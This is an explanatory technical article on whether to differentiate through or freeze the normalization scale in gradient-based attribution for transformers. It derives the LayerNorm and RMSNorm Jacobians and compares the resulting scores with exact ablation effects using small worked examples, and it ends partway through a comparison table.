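# Backpropagating through the layer norm Jacobian in gradient-based attribution

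## Normalization layers, ablation and gradient estimates

Gradient-based attribution methods estimate how much each internal part of a neural network contributes to one of its outputs. After the network runs on an input, a second computation, the backward pass, works from the output back toward the input to find the gradients, which are the rates at which the output would change if each internal number changed slightly. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, the backward pass crosses many normalization layers, each of which divides a vector by a measure of that vector's size. Some researchers let the divisor vary with the vector when they compute the gradient, as it does in the real network, and others treat it as a constant. The two options can give very different scores.

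### What a normalization layer does

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Attention heads, which move information between positions, and MLP layers, which work on one position at a time, read from this vector and add their outputs back to it. A "component" is any part that adds to the stream, down to a single neuron inside an MLP. The residual stream is therefore the sum of everything written to it so far. Nanda uses this in *Attribution Patching* to break the score of a large piece into scores for its parts.

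Components don't read that sum directly. In the usual layout, each attention layer and each MLP layer takes a copy of the stream and normalizes it first. One more normalization layer sits at the end, just before the model converts the final vector into logits, which are scores for each possible next token. The classic version is LayerNorm. For a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, write it as

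$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta,\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2+\epsilon}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The model learns the gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ in training. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero; PyTorch, the machine-learning library, sets it to 0.00001 by default. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, is the same thing without the mean and the bias. In the form that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives,

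$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i=\frac{\gamma_i x_i}{\sqrt{\epsilon+\overline{x^2}}},$$

where $\overline{x^2}$ is the average of the squared entries. In both cases the divisor is the normalization scale, written $\sigma$ from here on.

Most of this is linear. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by a fixed "centering" matrix $C = I-\frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, and applying the gain is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix. The bias is a fixed shift. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) puts the pieces together, and with $x$ as a column vector the result is

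$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,C\,x+\beta.$$

The only nonlinear part left is the scalar $1/\sigma(x)$. Baroni and colleagues note that, in practice, you can fold the centering, gain and bias into the weights of neighboring layers, but the model still has to divide by $\sigma(x)$ every time it runs.

The scale $\sigma$ matters because every component's output in the stream is divided by it. Doubling the whole vector leaves the normalized vector unchanged (ignoring $\epsilon$). Enlarging one component's output usually changes $\sigma$, which rescales every other component's contribution at that position. If $\sigma$ were constant, neither effect would occur, and each component would have a well-defined share of the layer's output.

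### Ablation and its cheap estimates

The most direct way to test whether a component matters is to change its output and rerun the model. Ablation removes the output or replaces it with something uninformative, such as zeros or an average. Activation patching, which is more targeted, replaces it with the same component's output on a different input.

Nanda's running example uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In a second prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is "John". The metric, the one output number to explain, is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The experiment copies one head's output from the first run into the second and measures how far the metric moves back toward "Mary". If it moves a lot, that head carries information about who the recipient is.

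In symbols, let $x$ be the input on which the model runs, $x'$ the input that supplies the replacement, $n(x)$ the output of component $n$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the metric. The effect of the patch is

$$I(n)=\mathcal{L}\big(x \mid n\leftarrow n(x')\big)-\mathcal{L}(x).$$

Patching takes a lot of compute because every patch needs its own forward pass. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion separate neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in the language model Chinchilla 70B.

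Attribution patching replaces all those reruns with a linear estimate. It multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient of the metric:

$$\hat I(n)=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n=n(x)}.$$

This requires two forward passes, one per input, and one backward pass, after which the estimate for every component takes almost no extra compute. Nanda roughly estimates a 30,000-fold speedup for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Nanda mostly patches from the run with the right answer into the other run, while Kramár and colleagues do the reverse. In both cases the gradient comes from the run that receives the patch.

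The formula extrapolates linearly from one point, so it can be inaccurate where the model is nonlinear. Integrated gradients, a related method that needs more compute, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input and multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline.

### Two gradients, one forward pass

All these estimates need the gradient of the metric at some point inside the network, and that gradient usually has to come back through several normalization layers. Let $g$ be the gradient that arrives at the output of one of them. If the scale counts as a constant, fixed at the value $\sigma_0$ it had on this input, the gradient at the layer's input is

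$$\frac{1}{\sigma_0}\,C\,(\gamma\odot g).$$

This is the frozen-scale gradient. The full gradient adds a term for how a change in $x$ alters the output through $\sigma$. Multiplying each gradient by the same change in activation gives two scores, and the scale term is the full-gradient score minus the frozen-scale score.

In code the difference is one call:

```python
xc = x - x.mean(-1, keepdim=True)
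scale = (xc.pow(2).mean(-1, keepdim=True) + eps).sqrt()

y = xc / scale * gain + bias            # full gradient
y = xc / scale.detach() * gain + bias   # frozen-scale gradient
```

In PyTorch, `detach()` returns the same value but separates it from the computation graph, so the backward pass treats it as a constant. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) present this as an "implementation trick" in *XAI for Transformers*, and it needs no other change to the layer. With the interpretability library TransformerLens, the same can be done without editing the model code. As Nanda describes it, you store the normalization scales from an ordinary run and patch them back in at the `hook_scale` hook, so no gradient flows through the computation of the scales. The stored values must come from the same input, or the forward pass changes too.

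The forward pass is identical with either method, including the logits and every activation. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, justify their use of a constant scale partly on this ground. This justification is weaker than it may sound, because the frozen-scale gradient is the true gradient of a slightly different network, which matches the real one on this input but responds differently when something changes. If you nudged an activation in the real model slightly and measured the result, you would recover the full gradient. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explicitly acknowledge the general problem in *Circuit Tracing*. Their simplified model reproduces the original's outputs exactly on the prompt under study, but they still have to test by perturbation whether it works the same way inside.

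### Who freezes the scale

Plain attribution patching keeps the LayerNorm derivative. Nanda found that its estimates are poor for whole residual-stream vectors and suggests freezing LayerNorm as a possible fix. He calls this principled if the model doesn't use LayerNorm to compute anything important and "pretty broken if it does". Kramár and colleagues expected the frozen version to do better on residual-stream patches, but left the experiment to others. Edge attribution patching, which scores connections between components, also uses ordinary backpropagation.

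Freezing the LayerNorm scale became part of transformer attribution largely through layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the output score backward and divides it among the inputs of each layer, and the total is supposed to stay the same. Ali and colleagues showed that multiplying ordinary gradients by inputs changes the total at every LayerNorm, and they froze the scale to fix this. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, distinguish methods in roughly the same way. Those that split a logit into additive contributions tend to treat the standard deviation as a constant, while plain gradient methods do not.

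Work on dictionary learning, which breaks activations into many features with only a few active at once, also mostly freezes the normalization scale. Baroni and colleagues call this the most common approach there. The best-known case is Anthropic's attribution graphs, described in *Circuit Tracing*, which map how features influence one another on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues stop the gradient at the normalization denominators, the attention patterns and the MLP outputs. The remaining computation is linear, so the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its input before the activation threshold.

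Two more recent methods reintroduce freezing to patching. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with coefficients from relevance propagation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduces GIM, which combines a frozen scale with two other changes to the backward pass. Freezing is also used outside language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in a diffusion model, freezing the LayerNorm denominator but still recomputing the mean, because subtracting the mean is already linear.

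| Method | Normalization scale | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching (Nanda) | variable | variable |
| Relevance propagation (Ali and colleagues) | constant | constant |
| Dictionary-feature circuits (He and colleagues) | constant | constant |
| Attribution graphs (Ameisen and colleagues) | constant | constant |
| Relevance patching (Rezaei Jafari and colleagues) | constant | constant |
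| GIM (Edin and colleagues) | constant | variable, with a flattened softmax |
| Diffusion circuits (*DifFRACT*) | constant | constant |

The last column matters when comparing methods, because almost none of them freezes the normalization scale and leaves everything else unchanged. When relevance patching beats attribution patching, the reason may be the frozen scale, the frozen attention weights, or the altered treatment of the MLPs.

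### What a score is supposed to predict

Which gradient is more accurate depends on the quantity it is meant to estimate. The researchers in the table are not all trying to estimate the same one, and there are at least three candidates.

One is the effect of a single ablation. You change one component, recompute everything after it, including every normalization scale, and record how the metric changes. This is the quantity $I(n)$ above, and Kramár et al. and Rezaei Jafari et al. both test their estimates against it.

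Another is the direct effect, the part that reaches the output without passing through later components. Baroni and colleagues compute it by subtracting a component's output from the final residual stream and applying the last LayerNorm again. This lets the final LayerNorm's scale change, whereas the common shortcut, direct logit attribution, holds it at its cached value. Direct effects can differ a lot from single-ablation effects, because later components often adjust when an earlier one changes. They also miss some important parts of a model. A head that writes at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the next-token prediction, even if later heads depend on it heavily.

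The third is the effect of a joint ablation, in which many components or input tokens change together. Edin and colleagues want their scores to predict this effect. They object to single ablations because removing one component shrinks the residual stream, and the normalization layer then amplifies what is left, which makes the component look less important than it is.

A toy example shows how much these can differ. The stream has two numbers, the RMSNorm has gain 1 and no $\epsilon$, and the metric is the first number after normalization. Two heads each write $(1,0)$ and the rest of the model writes $(0,2)$, so the stream is $(2,2)$, the scale is 2, and the metric is 1. Deleting one head changes the stream to $(1,2)$, which reduces the scale to about 1.58 and the metric by 0.37. Deleting both heads reduces the metric by 1, more than twice as much. With the scale held at 2, each head contributes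 exactly 0.5.

So 0.37 is the right score for the effect of removing one head alone, and 0.5 is the right score for that head's share of the two heads' combined effect. Which gradient does better depends on which of these someone wants to measure. For small enough changes, the full gradient is correct by definition, whether one component changes or many. Ablations are usually not small, and calculus alone can't determine which estimate will be more accurate.

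## What the derivative of the normalization step removes

The full gradient and the frozen-scale gradient differ by a term that comes from the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. Multiplying the Jacobian by a small change in the input gives the change in the output. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient at the layer's output by the Jacobian's transpose to get the gradient at its input.

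### The Jacobian, step by step

RMSNorm without its gain divides $x$ by $r=\sqrt{|x|^2/d+\epsilon}$, where $|x|$ is the length of the vector. The divisor changes with $x$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial x}=\frac{x^\top}{d\,r}.$$

The quotient rule then gives one term for the numerator and one for the divisor:

$$J=\frac{1}{r}I-\frac{1}{r^2}\,x\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial x}=\frac{1}{r}\left(I-\frac{xx^\top}{d\,r^2}\right).$$

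Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $xx^\top$ is the matrix whose entry in row $i$, column $j$ is $x_ix_j$. Freezing the scale deletes the second term and leaves $I/r$. *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025) gives the Jacobian entry by entry, and its off-diagonal entries are $-x_ix_j/(d\,r^3)$. Raising one positive input therefore lowers every other positive output, because it increases $r$, which divides every output. With a frozen scale, the off-diagonal entries are zero.

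LayerNorm needs one more step, because it subtracts the mean first. Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026), in *KiteNorm*, go through the derivation with $\epsilon$ left out. Subtracting the mean has the derivative $I-\frac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, which is the centering matrix $C$. The standard deviation changes at the rate $(x-\mu\mathbf 1)^\top/(d\sigma)$. If $z=(x-\mu\mathbf 1)/\sigma$ is the normalized vector before gain and bias, the quotient rule gives

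$$J_{\mathrm{LN}}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\left(I-\frac{\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top}{d}-\frac{zz^\top}{d}\right).$$

The bias is a constant, so it drops out. The gain multiplies the outputs, so it stands to the left of the bracket, and RMSNorm's gain goes in the same place. In the backward direction the order reverses. The incoming gradient $g$ meets the gain first and the bracket second:

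$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(C-\frac{zz^\top}{d}\right)(\gamma\odot g).$$

The gain therefore affects what arrives at the bracket but can't restore anything that the bracket removes. Only the $zz^\top$ term separates this from the frozen-scale gradient, since both versions center. (If you copy the formula from a paper, check for the $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top/d$ term. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, leave it out of theirs, although the scaling result they draw from it survives.)

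### One direction disappears

Without $\epsilon$, $d\,r^2$ equals $|x|^2$, and the RMSNorm bracket becomes $I-\hat x\hat x^\top$, where $\hat x=x/|x|$ is the unit vector along $x$. This matrix is an orthogonal projection that removes the part of a vector along $x$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Trochelmann and colleagues prove the corresponding result for LayerNorm, whose bracket removes two directions, the all-ones direction and $z$.

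So a small change along the residual vector doesn't affect the layer's output, and a small change orthogonal to it is divided by the scale, as if the layer were linear. Nanda describes the same geometry and compares the layer to projecting a point in the plane onto the unit circle.

You can check this in two dimensions with $n(x)=x/|x|$, which is RMSNorm without the factor $\sqrt d$. Take $x=(6,8)$. Its length is 10, the output is $(0.6,0.8)$, and the Jacobian is

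$$J=0.1\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the Jacobian by $x$ gives $0.1\,(3.84-3.84,\,-2.88+2.88)=(0,0)$. Multiplying it by $(-8,6)$, which is orthogonal to $x$, gives $(-0.8,0.6)$, the same as dividing $(-8,6)$ by a constant 10. Most changes to $x$ lie between these two cases. For example, increasing the first entry of $x$ changes the output at a rate of $(0.064,-0.048)$ with the full gradient and $(0.1,0)$ with the frozen scale.

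Rescaling the input $x$ leaves the output unchanged, as *Layer Normalization* (2016) notes for LayerNorm and *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) notes for RMSNorm. Moving along $x$ only rescales it, so the derivative in that direction must be zero, whatever the other details of the formula. The same argument applies to other kinds of normalization. *A theoretical framework for deep locally connected ReLU network* (2018) derives the matching projection for batch normalization, which normalizes each feature across many examples.

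The small constant $\epsilon$ breaks the invariance slightly. Write $s$ for the mean square of the entries (after centering, for LayerNorm). *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) keeps $\epsilon$ in the LayerNorm derivative and finds that the bracket subtracts only a fraction $s/(s+\epsilon)$ of the direction along the vector. What remains is

$$1-\frac{s}{s+\epsilon}=\frac{\epsilon}{s+\epsilon}.$$

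With $s=1$ and PyTorch's default $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 gets through. If $s$ were as small as $\epsilon$, half would get through. For an ordinary residual stream, you can treat the removal as complete, so the formulas below set $\epsilon$ to zero unless it appears explicitly.

### The scale term

Suppose the metric reads the normalized vector linearly, $f(x)=w\cdot n(x)$, as a logit does after the final normalization. The vector $w$ includes the gain, and $f$ excludes any constant bias. Let $\delta$ be the change in $x$ that a patch or an ablation makes. The frozen-scale score is $w\cdot\delta/|x|$ in the convention $n(x)=x/|x|$. The full-gradient score is

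$$w\cdot J\delta=\frac{w\cdot\delta}{|x|}-\frac{(w\cdot x)(x\cdot\delta)}{|x|^3}.$$

Since $w\cdot x/|x|$ is just $f(x)$, this becomes

$$\text{full score}=\text{frozen score}-f(x)\,\frac{x\cdot\delta}{|x|^2}.$$

The last part, including its minus sign, is the scale term. The formula is the same for RMSNorm, where the factors of $d$ cancel, and for LayerNorm once you replace $x$ with the centered vector.

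The fraction $x\cdot\delta/|x|^2$ measures the overlap between the change $\delta$ and the stream $x$. It equals the cosine of the angle between them times the ratio of their lengths, $|\delta|/|x|$. Nanda expects it to be small for small patches, because unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. In GPT-2 Small, with $d=768$, the cosine between two random vectors is typically around 0.04, so a random patch a tenth as long as the stream has an overlap of about 0.004.

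Deleting a component is less favorable because the component is part of $x$. Even if it is orthogonal to everything else in the stream, its overlap is $|c|^2/|x|^2$, where $c$ is what it wrote. Whether components are orthogonal to the rest depends on the model. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, finds that each block's output is nearly orthogonal to the stream in untrained networks, while *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) reports that the two are often highly correlated early in training. Neither result establishes how large the overlaps are in a trained language model. Replacing the whole stream is worse still, because $\delta=x'-x$ contains all of $-x$. This is one reason Nanda's estimates for whole-stream patches were poor even near the end of the model, where he had expected almost linear behavior.

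The other factor, $f(x)$, has nothing to do with the component. It is the current value of the metric, and this is where the choice of metric matters a lot. Suppose the logits for "Mary" and "John" are 15 and 12. A component adds 0.5 to the "Mary" logit and nothing to the "John" logit, and makes up 5% of the stream by overlap. Deleting it gives these scores:

| Metric | Value | Frozen score | Scale term | Full score |
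|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Mary" logit | 15 | −0.50 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| "John" logit | 12 | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| "Mary" minus "John" | 3 | −0.50 | +0.15 | −0.35 |

The scale term reverses the sign of the score for the raw "Mary" logit but only shrinks the score for the logit difference. If the difference were zero, each component's score would be the same under both gradients, however large its overlap. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the part of a raw logit that is shared by all logits doesn't affect the model's predictions. That part is still included in $f(x)$, so it affects the scale term.

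The formula applies only after subtracting any constant bias, since changing the scale does not affect such a bias. Nanda estimates that a bias folded out of the final LayerNorm favors "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, out of a total difference of about 3. The sign of $f$ also depends on which run receives the patch. When the patch goes into the run with the wrong answer, the logit difference there is usually negative, and the scale term changes sign with it.

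For a metric that isn't linear in the normalized vector, $g\cdot n(x)$ takes the place of $f(x)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the metric at the normalized vector. For a token's log-probability, $g\cdot n(x)$ is the token's logit minus the probability-weighted average of all logits, again without biases. This difference approaches zero as the model becomes certain of the token, though the frozen score also shrinks.

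### Scores that add up to zero

The components' overlaps $x\cdot c_i/|x|^2$ always sum to 1, because $x=\sum_i c_i$ when the components include the embedding (the vector that the token starts with) and any biases.

Now score the deletion of each component separately, with $\delta_i=-c_i$. The frozen scores add up to

$$\sum_i\frac{w\cdot(-c_i)}{|x|}=-\frac{w\cdot x}{|x|}=-f(x).$$

The scale terms add up to $+f(x)$, so the full-gradient scores add up to zero. Take the stream $(6,8)$ again, let one component write $(6,0)$ and the other $(0,8)$, and use the first entry of the normalized vector as the metric:

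| Deleted component | Frozen score | Scale term | Full score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $(6,0)$ | −0.600 | +0.216 | −0.384 |
| $(0,8)$ | 0 | +0.384 | +0.384 |
| Total | −0.600 | +0.600 | 0 |

The second component writes nothing to the first entry, but its full score is as large as that of the component that wrote the 6. This score reflects a real effect, because deleting the 8 shrinks the divisor and raises the metric from 0.6 to 1. Freezing the scale omits this effect from the score.

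The sum rule requires replacing each component with zero. If you instead replace each component with its average, and the averages add up to $m$, the full-gradient total is $w\cdot Jm$, which is zero when $m$ points along $x$ but generally not otherwise.

Ali and colleagues found the same cancellation in terms of "relevance", which for them is each number times its gradient, $\mathcal R(x_i)=x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Deleting a number gives the same score with the opposite sign. Conservation would require equal totals at a layer's input and output. For the core of LayerNorm, without gain and bias, they prove instead that

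$$\sum_i\mathcal R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i\mathcal R(y_i),$$

where $y$ is the layer's output. The proof treats the two steps of LayerNorm separately. Centering is linear and preserves the total. Rescaling multiplies it by $1-\frac1N\sum_i y_i^2$, where $N$ is the number of entries, and the mean square of the normalized entries is almost exactly 1. The factor in front equals $\epsilon/(\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x])$, which is the same sliver that survives the projection. Ali and colleagues call the result a "relevance collapse".

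When they freeze the divisor, the whole layer becomes the linear map $\alpha Cx$, with $\alpha=1/\sqrt{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}$, and the total attribution score is the same before and after the layer. When they also freeze the attention weights, they find that the scores over a whole network add up to roughly its output. They attribute the small gaps mainly to biases.

In *LibraGrad*, a paper on vision transformers, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) place this in a broader pattern. They count biases as inputs that can receive scores, so a linear layer's scores add up to its output. If two such functions are multiplied, the scores add up to twice the output, and if one is divided by the other, they add up to zero. You can see why by doubling the inputs and biases together, which doubles a linear function, quadruples a product of two, and leaves a quotient unchanged. LayerNorm's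 denominator doesn't exactly meet the conditions of their quotient theorem, so they prove separately that its scores go to zero as $\epsilon$ does. Treating the denominator as a constant restores the total. For products, they can instead halve the gradient to each factor, which they do in MLPs that multiply two branches together.

How much this counts against the full gradient is debatable. Mehri and colleagues call the negative signals that denominators receive "counterproductive", which is a reasonable complaint if the scores are supposed to divide up the output. But if the scores are supposed to predict the effect of increasing every component by 1% together, they should total zero, because the normalized vector doesn't change. The frozen-scale gradient would wrongly predict a 1% rise in $f$. Conservation is also a weak test by itself, since a method that assigned the entire output to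 the embedding and nothing to any head would pass it.

### Many layers

In a full model the gradient usually has several routes back, and the position of the normalization layers determines which routes pass through a projection. In the usual "pre-norm" layout, each attention or MLP layer (a sublayer, from here on) reads a normalized copy of the stream. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream before sublayer $\ell$, and $o_\ell$ is what the sublayer writes, then

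$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+o_\ell,\qquad o_\ell=F_\ell(N(h_{\ell-1})).$$

The Jacobian of this step is $I+J_FJ_N$, as *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) sets out for attention. The identity carries the gradient past the normalization, and only the second route passes through the projection. Writing $g_\ell$ for the full gradient of the metric at $h_\ell$,

$$g_{\ell-1}=g_\ell+J_N^\top J_F^\top g_\ell.$$

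The second term is orthogonal to $h_{\ell-1}$, but the first usually isn't. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) states the general condition for a gradient to be exactly orthogonal to its vector: the loss must depend on the vector only through its normalized version, and $\epsilon$ must be negligible. In a pre-norm model, two kinds of vector meet this condition: the copy of a stream vector used only by one sublayer, and the last stream vector, which is used only by the final normalization. An earlier stream vector also affects the output through later additions, so its gradient keeps a component along it.

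The size of that component follows from the equation above. Taking the dot product with $h_{\ell-1}$ removes the second term, which leaves

$$h_{\ell-1}\cdot g_{\ell-1}=h_{\ell-1}\cdot g_\ell=h_\ell\cdot g_\ell-o_\ell\cdot g_\ell.$$

At the last stream vector the product is zero. Working backward from there gives, at every token position separately,

$$h_\ell\cdot g_\ell=-\sum_{k>\ell}o_k\cdot g_k.$$

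At the very start of the model, $h_0$ is the embedding. The zero-ablation scores of the embedding and of every sublayer's output therefore add up to zero in the whole network, even though these scores include all the indirect effects through later layers. There is a simple way to see why. If you scaled up everything written at one position by 1%, every later normalization would undo it, and every sublayer would compute what it computed before. (This assumes that nothing reads the stream without normalizing it first.)

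In a two-step example, the stream starts at $h_0=(6,8)$, which normalizes to $(0.6,0.8)$. One sublayer multiplies the first normalized entry by 15 and writes $(9,0)$, so the stream becomes $(15,8)$, with length 17. The metric is the second entry after the final normalization, $8/17\approx0.471$. The gradient at the last stream vector is about $(-0.0244,0.0458)$, which is orthogonal to $(15,8)$. The gradient at the starting vector is about $(-0.0479,0.0634)$, and its dot product with $(6,8)$ is 0.220. The attribution score is therefore −0.220 for deleting the starting vector, and it is +0.220 for deleting the sublayer's output.

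The $-f$ total for frozen scores does not extend in the same way, because it holds only for contributions that meet at one normalization layer. An early component's frozen score already includes part of what later components output because of it, so adding scores from different depths counts the same contribution more than once.

The difference between the two gradients does have a simple form across layers. Let $x_j$ be the vector entering normalization layer $j$ (centered, for LayerNorm) and $n_j$ its normalized version before the gain. Let $g_j$ be the full gradient at $n_j$. Finally, let $\delta_j$ be the change that would arrive at that layer in the linear approximation with every scale held fixed. Then

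$$\text{scale term}=-\sum_j(g_j\cdot n_j)\,\frac{x_j\cdot\delta_j}{|x_j|^2}.$$

Each normalization layer that the change reaches contributes one term. In the example, deleting the 6 from the starting vector gives a frozen score of zero, because the metric depends only on the second entry and nothing writes to it. The full score is +0.287, the sum of +0.366 from the final normalization and −0.079 from the one in front of the sublayer. Terms from different layers can partly cancel, as they do here, so a large effect at one layer doesn't guarantee a large difference in the final score.

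The original transformer used the "post-norm" layout, which adds first and then normalizes the sum: $h_\ell=N(h_{\ell-1}+F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}))$. Its Jacobian is $J_N(I+J_F)$, so the gradient always passes back through the projection. This makes the gradient exactly orthogonal to the summed vector just before each normalization. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) uses this orthogonality in its analysis of training failures. The gradient can still have a component along the vector just after each normalization, because the next sublayer reads that vector directly and adds its output to it.

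The factor $1/\sigma$ also behaves differently in the two layouts. Trochelmann and colleagues show that a LayerNorm Jacobian can stretch a vector by at most the largest gain (in absolute value) divided by $\sigma$. These factors multiply along every route in a post-norm model, while the identity route in a pre-norm model passes through only the final normalization. The residual stream grows with depth, however, and *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) finds that this growth shrinks gradients through the final normalization by a factor of $\sqrt L$ in a model with $L$ layers. Freezing the scale doesn't change any of this, because it keeps the division by $\sigma$ and drops only the projection.

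Everett tested that separation in untrained post-norm networks of MLP blocks, 256 numbers wide. In these networks the gradient loses rank with depth, meaning it spans fewer and fewer directions. Everett removed the projection by stopping the gradient through the scale, and the rank collapsed just as badly. The projection accounted for at most 0.4% of the full rank. This shows that losing one direction out of 256 hardly matters for how gradients spread through a network. It is much weaker evidence about attribution, where the lost direction is the stream itself, the vector that all the components add up to.

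A third layout, which Kan and colleagues call Peri-LN, puts normalization on both sides of each sublayer. They list Google's open models Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 among those that use it. Let $u$ be a sublayer's output before the second normalization. The full gradient there is orthogonal to $u$, so deleting all of $u$ scores exactly zero, even though the real deletion removes the sublayer's whole contribution. The scores of the individual attention heads whose outputs add up to $u$ must therefore sum to zero. This particular cancellation disappears if you measure the output after the second normalization.

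### Edges into one component

The same issue comes up in edge scores. An edge runs from an earlier component $u$ to a later component $v$. To score it, you change only the copy of $u$'s output that $v$ reads and leave $u$'s effect on everything else alone. If $v$ reads the stream $h=\sum_u c_u$ through a normalization layer, and $g_v$ is the gradient at its normalized input, the zero-ablation score of an edge is

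$$e_{u\to v}=-c_u\cdot J_N^\top g_v.$$

This treats the stream before normalization as $v$'s input. Adding up all the edges into $v$ gives

$$\sum_u e_{u\to v}=-h\cdot J_N^\top g_v=-(J_Nh)\cdot g_v=0.$$

The total is zero however important $v$ is. An attention head has separate query, key and value inputs, and the scores of the edges into each input sum to zero. So if one edge into $v$ has a positive score, negative scores on other edges must offset it, and some of those may reflect only the shared divisor. Keeping only the edges with the largest absolute scores may therefore include some of these edges.

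Taking the input after normalization instead means dividing each $c_u$ by the recorded scale and multiplying by $g_v$. This freezes the scale for this layer, and the scores (without gain or centering) add up to $-n(h)\cdot g_v$, which is usually not zero. The gradient $g_v$ may still include the derivatives of all later scales, so an implementation can unintentionally freeze one normalization layer while differentiating through the others.

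If you patch in activations from a second prompt instead of zeros, the total is no longer fixed at zero. The current stream still drops out because $J_Nh=0$, so the total is $(J_Nh')\cdot g_v$, where $h'$ is the stream from the second prompt. This makes the zero-ablation total more useful for checking code. If that total is clearly different from zero with the full gradient, either the list of edges is missing something, such as the embedding or a bias, or the code has frozen the scale somewhere.

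## Scores with and without the derivative, compared with the exact effect of one layer

When a metric is a linear function of a single normalization layer's output, the exact effect of any change has a closed form, so you can check the full-gradient and frozen-scale scores against it by hand. The examples below use small invented vectors, not measurements from a trained model. They include no other layers, so any error in a score must come from the normalization step.

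The metric is again $f(x)=w\cdot x/|x|$, with gain, biases and centering handled as before.

### The exact effect

Let $\delta$ be the change that a patch or an ablation makes to $x$, and let

$$s=\frac{|x|}{|x+\delta|}.$$

If the change shortens the vector, $s$ is greater than 1 and the layer magnifies whatever is left. The new value of the metric is

$$f(x+\delta)=\frac{w\cdot(x+\delta)}{|x+\delta|}=s\left(\frac{w\cdot x}{|x|}+\frac{w\cdot\delta}{|x|}\right).$$

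The first fraction in the bracket is $f(x)$ and the second is the frozen-scale score, written $F$ here. Subtracting the old value gives

$$\text{exact effect}=sF+(s-1)f(x).$$

The term $sF$ is the change's own contribution at the new scale, and $(s-1)f(x)$ is the effect of rescaling everything that was already there. This decomposition is exact, and it remains exact with $\epsilon$ included as long as $s$ is the ratio of the old normalization scale to the new one.

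Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the same identity for a head in the last attention layer of a model that runs attention and MLP layers in parallel. The output of such a head goes straight to the final normalization. In their example, $s$ is 1.02 and two tokens' logits differ by 10, so rescaling alone changes the difference by 0.2. They regard a head's direct effect as significant from about 1 logit, so 0.2 is not negligible.

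The frozen score is exact when $s=1$, that is, when the change leaves the length of the vector as it was. Otherwise its error is

$$F-\text{exact}=\left(\frac{|x+\delta|}{|x|}-1\right)f(x+\delta),$$

which is the fractional change in length times the metric after the change. If a patch lengthens the stream by 5% and leaves the metric at 8, the frozen score is 0.4 too high, whatever else the patch did.

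For the full gradient, take $\delta$ to be small. Then $s\approx1-x\cdot\delta/|x|^2$, and after dropping products of small quantities the identity becomes

$$\text{exact effect}\approx F-f(x)\,\frac{x\cdot\delta}{|x|^2}.$$

This is the full-gradient score, with the scale term from the previous section on the right. Its error shrinks with the square of the patch size, so halving the patch's length cuts the error to about a quarter. The two gradients differ only by a multiple of $x$, so any difference between the scores comes from the component of $\delta$ along $x$. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (Zhang, Wang and Lin, 2026) derives this gradient difference for the normalization of attention queries.

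### Five changes to one vector

Take $x=(6,8)$, which has length 10. With $w=(5,5)$ the metric is 7, and with $w=(0,5)$ it is 4.

| $w$ | Change | $s$ | Exact | Frozen | Full |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $(5,5)$ | remove $(6,0)$ | 1.25 | −2 | −3 | −0.48 |
| $(5,5)$ | remove $(0,8)$ | 1.67 | −2 | −4 | +0.48 |
| $(5,5)$ | remove $(3,4)$ | 2 | 0 | −3.5 | 0 |
| $(5,5)$ | replace $x$ by $(-6,8)$ | 1 | −6 | −6 | −0.96 |
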